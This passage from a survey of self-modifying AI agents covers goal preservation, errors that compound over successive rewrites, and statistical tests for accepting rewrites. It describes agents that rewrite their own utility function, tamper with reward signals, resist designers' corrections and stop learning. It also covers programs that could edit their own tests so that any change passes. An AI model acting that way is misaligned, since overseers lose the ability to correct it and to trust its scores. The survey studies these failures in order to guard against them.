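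The proof assumes a constant discount factor and an environment that can neither read nor change the agent's program. The second assumption excludes the blackmailer who studies an agent's code. The proof also assumes that the agent rewrites itself only for a strict gain. Hibbard defends this rule by asking why an agent would bother to change itself for no gain.

Everitt and colleagues point out that without that rule, the proof shows only that at least one of the best policies does not modify itself. Another policy with the same value might rewrite itself constantly. They add that Hibbard's result also holds for an agent that doesn't realise its rewrites will affect its behaviour. Such an agent expects neither gain nor loss from a rewrite.

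### Which agents keep their goal

Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents by how they value the future. A *hedonistic* agent judges each later outcome by the goal it will have at that time. An *ignorant* agent judges by its present goal and assumes that it will keep following its present policy, even if it modifies itself. A *realistic* agent also judges by its present goal, but accounts for how modifying itself will change what it does.

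One example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and earns reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets the program replace its own utility function with one that always returns 1.

Suppose good play earns 0.5 per step on average, careless play earns nothing, and $\gamma = 0.9$. A utility of 1 at every step is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, so good play for ever is worth 5. The program can make a good move now and change its goal in the same step. All later moves will then score equally under the new goal, so suppose the program plays them carelessly.

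| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing the goal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic program counts the utility that its future self will assign. In the worst case, once it has changed its goal, it acts only to survive and keep collecting utility from the new one, and may be hard to stop. The ignorant program predicts that it will keep playing well after such a change, so it might make one by accident. Only the realistic program predicts that its successor would stop trying to win.

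Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy a realistic agent switches to acts as well as the original one, judged by the original goal. A worse successor would do worse after some observation, and since the agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, switching to it would have a lower expected value than keeping the original policy. The proof doesn't need Hibbard's rule about strict gains, because the agent may break ties in any way.

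The guarantee covers only situations that the agent reaches. The agent's successor may have absurd plans for other situations. These plans do no harm in this model because nobody inspects the agent's policy, but in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, such a plan could cost the agent a million dollars.

The theorem doesn't rule out the program tampering with the chessboard software to make it report a win. Hibbard's main proposal for preventing this kind of tampering is to define utility in terms of the world as the agent's learned model represents it, instead of in terms of what the agent observes. In his two small examples, such an agent doesn't tamper with its observations, because false ones would make it worse at estimating the facts its utility depends on. He does not prove this for agents in general.

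A realistic agent's tendency to preserve its goal can also be a problem. If its designers made a mistake in the goal, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the goal to change as the agent learned more about what they wanted, the agent has a reason to stop learning. It may also remove any instruction to explore at random, since exploring usually lowers its expected utility.

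### Imperfect agents

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent always takes the best action. Tětek and colleagues drop this assumption and study four kinds of imperfection:

- An *ε-optimiser* may choose an action whose expected value is up to ε below the best.
- An *ε-misaligned* agent's utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step.
- An *ε-ignorant* agent's probability for any event at the next step is wrong by up to ε.
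- An *impatient* agent discounts the future too steeply.

They calculate the most that each agent can lose from step $t$ onwards, valued as of step $t$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, no agent can earn more than 10, and the results for the first three agents are as follows.

| Agent | Largest possible loss | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| ε-optimiser | $\min\left(\dfrac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \dfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$ | 0.01 at step 1, about 1 at step 45, all 10 by step 67 |
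| ε-misaligned | $\dfrac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$ | 0.2 at every step |
| ε-ignorant | $\dfrac{2}{1-\gamma} - \dfrac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$ | About 1.65 at every step |

Only the ε-optimiser's possible loss grows with time, and it grows exponentially. A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ is discounted to $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at step 1. The agent can therefore adopt a successor that will lose all value from step 67 onwards, because at step 1 the discounted loss is less than 0.01. An ε-optimiser that couldn't modify itself would still be nearly optimal at step 67, so its choice at any step would never lose more than ε. The possible loss from self-modification grows faster when discounting is steeper.

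The loss can also come soon but with low probability. Suppose a certain observation has a one in a thousand chance of coming next, and a new policy would respond to it with an act that reduces all later utility to zero. The agent would then lose 9 units of utility, an expected loss of 0.009, so an ε-optimiser may adopt the policy.

The misaligned and ignorant agents make the best choices by their own mistaken standards, so they don't switch to a policy that looks worse to them. Their later selves therefore have the same errors, but no larger ones. These errors can still do harm. An agent whose utility function is wrong in random places can expect to lose a quarter as much as one whose utility function is wrong in the worst possible places.

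Self-modification doesn't make an agent's impatience worse, but impatience can lose the agent a great deal of utility from the start. Suppose the right discount factor is 0.99 and the agent uses 0.9. It can have full utility for seven steps and nothing afterwards, or nothing for seven steps and full utility afterwards. By its own discounting, the seven steps are worth 5.2 and everything after them 4.8, so it takes the seven steps. By the right discounting, that choice is worth 6.8 and the other 93.2.

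These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly. If the discount factor expresses what matters, the ε-optimiser's losses are as small as they look at step 1. They become serious if designers discount the future only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. The analysis also leaves out people who might notice the decline and correct it. It is an open question whether an agent that knew it was fallible would be more reluctant to modify itself, since its reasoning about its errors would be subject to the same errors.

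### Accepting a rewrite by proof or by test

Real programs can't calculate the best action, so a self-modifying program needs a way to decide which rewrites to accept. The Gödel machine accepts a rewrite only after proving that it yields higher utility than leaving the code alone.

To justify a rewrite, the machine must prove that making it now is worth more than leaving its code alone and continuing to search. The proof must account for the better rewrites it may find later. Schmidhuber concludes that, relative to its axioms and resources, the machine never gets stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one.

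The machine must ignore every improvement that it can't prove. It may fail to find a proof because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time. The Löbian obstacle may also prevent a proof when a rewrite is useful only because the new version will act on its own proofs. People adopt unproved improvements all the time by trying them out, which counts against Schmidhuber's view that this limitation isn't troubling because people can't do much without a proof either.

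In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that does the same. They argue that in practice nobody can prove that a change to a complex AI system is beneficial. For example, a new testing tool might help a program built on one language model and hinder one built on another.

Their system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and some code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model stays fixed, and the agent rewrites the code around it. Each round has four steps:

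1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

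A new agent doesn't have to outscore its parent to be kept. Its score affects only how often it becomes a parent. The best agent on one benchmark had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents, and a rule that kept only agents that outscored their parents would have discarded both.

The researchers ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. They tested every agent on 10 tasks and, to save money, gave more tasks only to those that did well. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real Python projects, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0%.

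On the full Polyglot benchmark, the first agent solved 14.2% of tasks and the best one solved 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points instead of 24. Some shrinkage is expected when one picks the best of many agents on a small set of tasks, because luck probably contributed to the winner's score.

Two comparisons suggest that both self-modification and the archive helped. In one, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon slowed. In the other, each change had to build on the most recent working version, and one bad change made later improvements harder. The useful changes included tools for viewing part of a file and a routine that tried several solutions and had a model choose among them.

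### What a test leaves open

SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its standing. Zhang and colleagues already thought that language models had probably seen SWE-bench problems in training, and in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit that confirmed this for some of the problems. According to The Decoder's report *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the audit also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

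This weakens the result but doesn't overturn it. The first and last agents used the same language model, so memorised answers alone don't explain why the last one did better. But new tools and repeated attempts might have helped the model use what it remembered, and faulty tests might have penalised good changes. The results on other tasks are better evidence. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice as much as the original agent, although the system had never used Polyglot to select it. The agent that evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

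Even a faultless benchmark would test only a finite sample of what an agent might do. Many programs that behave differently outside the tests can pass all of them, just as many policies fit the lender's record.

Suppose a rewrite introduces a fault that appears in one case out of a thousand, as in the ε-optimiser's example. The chance that 200 randomly chosen tests all miss it is

$$0.999^{200} \approx 0.82.$$

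If the new version passes all 200 tests, one can be 95% confident only that it fails in fewer than about 1.5% of cases like those in the sample. If none of the tests involves a stranger who offers security, passing them doesn't show how the lender treats one.

Zhang and colleagues raise the same safety concern. If a benchmark leaves out a property that people care about, a system that selects for high scores on it could lose more of that property with every generation. They ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits, recorded all changes, and found no sign of harmful behaviour. They also suggest using the method to improve safety, which would require tests that measure safety.

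### Stricter tests

Many self-modifying programs use a simpler rule than the archive and keep any change that raises the score. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, compares this to a scientist who tests hundreds of hypotheses on one small dataset and publishes whatever looks significant. Some useless changes will raise the score by luck, and the program will keep them.

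The paper tests this with small language models that rewrite their own instructions for school mathematics problems. In one experiment, where a single change was known to help, the simple rule kept three or more changes per run, and 30–42% of those brought no improvement on fresh problems. In another, where no real improvement was available, it still kept 13–21 changes per run, and the weakest model got worse by 4.9 percentage points.

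ZayxShawn's alternative treats each decision as a bet. The old and new versions attempt the same problems, and the test counts only those that exactly one version solves. The program starts with a stake of 1 and, for each counted problem, bets half its current stake on the new version. The stake therefore grows by half when the new version wins and shrinks by half when it loses. The program accepts the change if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the new version is no better, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The program can therefore check the result after every problem without making the test less reliable.

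In all five runs of the first experiment, this rule accepted the useful change and no others. But the 5% limit applies to each proposed change separately, so after 100 useless proposals the program might have accepted five on average. The paper demonstrates the rule only on rewritten instructions, not on programs that edit their own code.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the risk over the program's whole life. They divide a total risk $\delta$ among all the tests it will ever run, for example by allowing test number $k$ a risk of

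$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

If $\delta$ is 5%, the allowances are 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on, and their total never exceeds 5%. The chance that the program ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement is therefore at most 5%. This answers one argument for relying on proof, that statistical errors add up over a long series of self-modifications.

This guarantee requires more evidence for later changes. By the paper's formula, about 2,400 paired comparisons are enough for a 90% chance of recognising a ten-point improvement on the first test, and about 5,000 are enough on the hundredth. The guarantee also doesn't imply that a program will ever get better, because a program can avoid all false improvements by rejecting every change.

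"Improvement" here means a higher average score on a specified set of tasks. If those tasks leave something out, the program can satisfy the guarantee and still get worse at it. The guarantee also applies only to what the program tested. If it tests one trained model, it has evidence about that model but not about the training method, which might produce a worse model next time.

An accepted change can also alter the conditions under which people use the program. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a similar scheme that corrects for this and rejects doubtful changes. The paper does not claim to prove the whole scheme safe, because the program that proposes the changes might learn to exploit any leeway in the tests.

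Other criteria protect what the agent can already do. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) requires a minimum gain and limits how much worse the new version may do on a set of retained tasks. This resembles checking a new rule against the record, except that it compares the quality of the results instead of the actions. However, requiring a minimum gain eventually stops all change. For example, an agent that already succeeds 96% of the time cannot improve by a required 5 percentage points.

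Another approach evaluates an agent by its descendants. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which succeeds Zhang and colleagues' system and guides its search by how productive a whole family of agents is. This approach is closer to the original Gödel machine, which also evaluates a rewrite by what it makes possible later.

### What must stay fixed

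Zhang and colleagues' system could not change its benchmarks or the procedure that managed the archive. Wu and colleagues' guarantee likewise holds only if the program cannot rewrite the tests, the rule for accepting changes or the record of how much risk it has used up, because a program that could edit these might accept any change. But *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that some other systems, including Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

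Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, asks whether a system remains the same system if nothing in it has to stay fixed. Suppose the lender describes itself as careful because few of its borrowers default. It then changes both its policy and its definition of default, so that a late payment no longer counts. It can still call itself careful, but the word no longer has the same meaning.

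Perrier represents such a system by three operators, which turn one state of the system into another. $U$ updates the system, $D$ applies the tests by which it tells its features apart, and $R$ produces its description of itself. The expression

$$[U, D] = UD - DU$$

is zero if the order of updating and testing makes no difference. Perrier proves that if $R$ is built from $D$ and from parts that the update leaves alone, then $[U, R]$ is a sum of terms that each contain $[U, D]$. So when an update interferes with the tests, it also interferes with the self-description, unless the terms happen to cancel. The lender gets one result if it describes itself and then updates the description, and another if it updates itself first.

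Perrier concludes that such a system has an identity only relative to something that an observer chooses to treat as fixed. For the lender, this might be its legal registration or its original goal. The mathematics supports the weaker claim that a property that survives both updating and testing also survives the combination $[U, D]$. This follows automatically and rules nothing out, so a particular system might still have some property that survives every change it can make to itself.

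The paper is also unclear about existing systems. Perrier first lists Zhang and colleagues' system as one with a fixed benchmark, which is accurate, but later gives it as an example of a system that can change its own tests.

Trusting a successor may only require specifying which standard stays fixed. Everitt and colleagues evaluate every later policy by the agent's original utility function, and their theorem holds however much the rest of the agent changes. Wu and colleagues allow the tests themselves to change, but require a separate justification for each change because approval under the old tests doesn't extend to new ones.
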